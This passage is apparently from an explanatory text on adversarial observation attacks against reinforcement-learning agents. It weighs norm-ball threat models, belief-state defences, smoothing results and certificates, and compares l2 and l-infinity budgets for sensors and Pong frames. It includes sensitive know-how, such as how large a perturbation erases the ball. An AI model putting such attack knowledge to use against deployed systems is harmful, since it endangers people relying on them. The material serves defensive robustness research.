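A defender can also use the norm ball while the agent is running. Sun and Zheng's belief about the true state includes only reachable states within the budget of the latest observation. If the attacker respects the budget, the true state is always in that set, but an attacker who shows the agent an entirely invented game can make the set wrong or empty.

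Norm-based defences have limits even against the norm-bounded attacks they are designed to resist. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests, smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at an l2 budget of 0.05, but only 15% at 0.2.

The case for l2 is best when the observation is a handful of sensor readings. Suppose a vehicle's position reading has a typical error of 2 metres and its speed reading an error of 0.5 metres per second. Dividing each error by its typical size gives the distance

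$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\delta_{\text{position}}}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\delta_{\text{speed}}}{0.5}\right)^2}$$

A position error of 6 metres is then a distance of 3. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, 95% of them fall within a distance of 2.45, so a certificate with that radius has a clear physical meaning. This requires the scaling to reflect the sensor's accuracy. If each measurement is instead divided by its largest reading, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker shift one measurement by a fifth of its maximum, which is probably far more than a working sensor's error.

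For images, an l2 budget can't both cover ordinary noise and exclude changes that matter. Independent camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a typical l2 norm of 0.84 on an 84 by 84 frame, and erasing the ball in the Pong example takes 0.85. A budget that comfortably covers the noise therefore also lets the attacker erase the ball. An l-infinity budget of one grey level prevents this and is a reasonable stand-in for an invisible change, but a certificate at that budget doesn't cover a slightly brighter screen.
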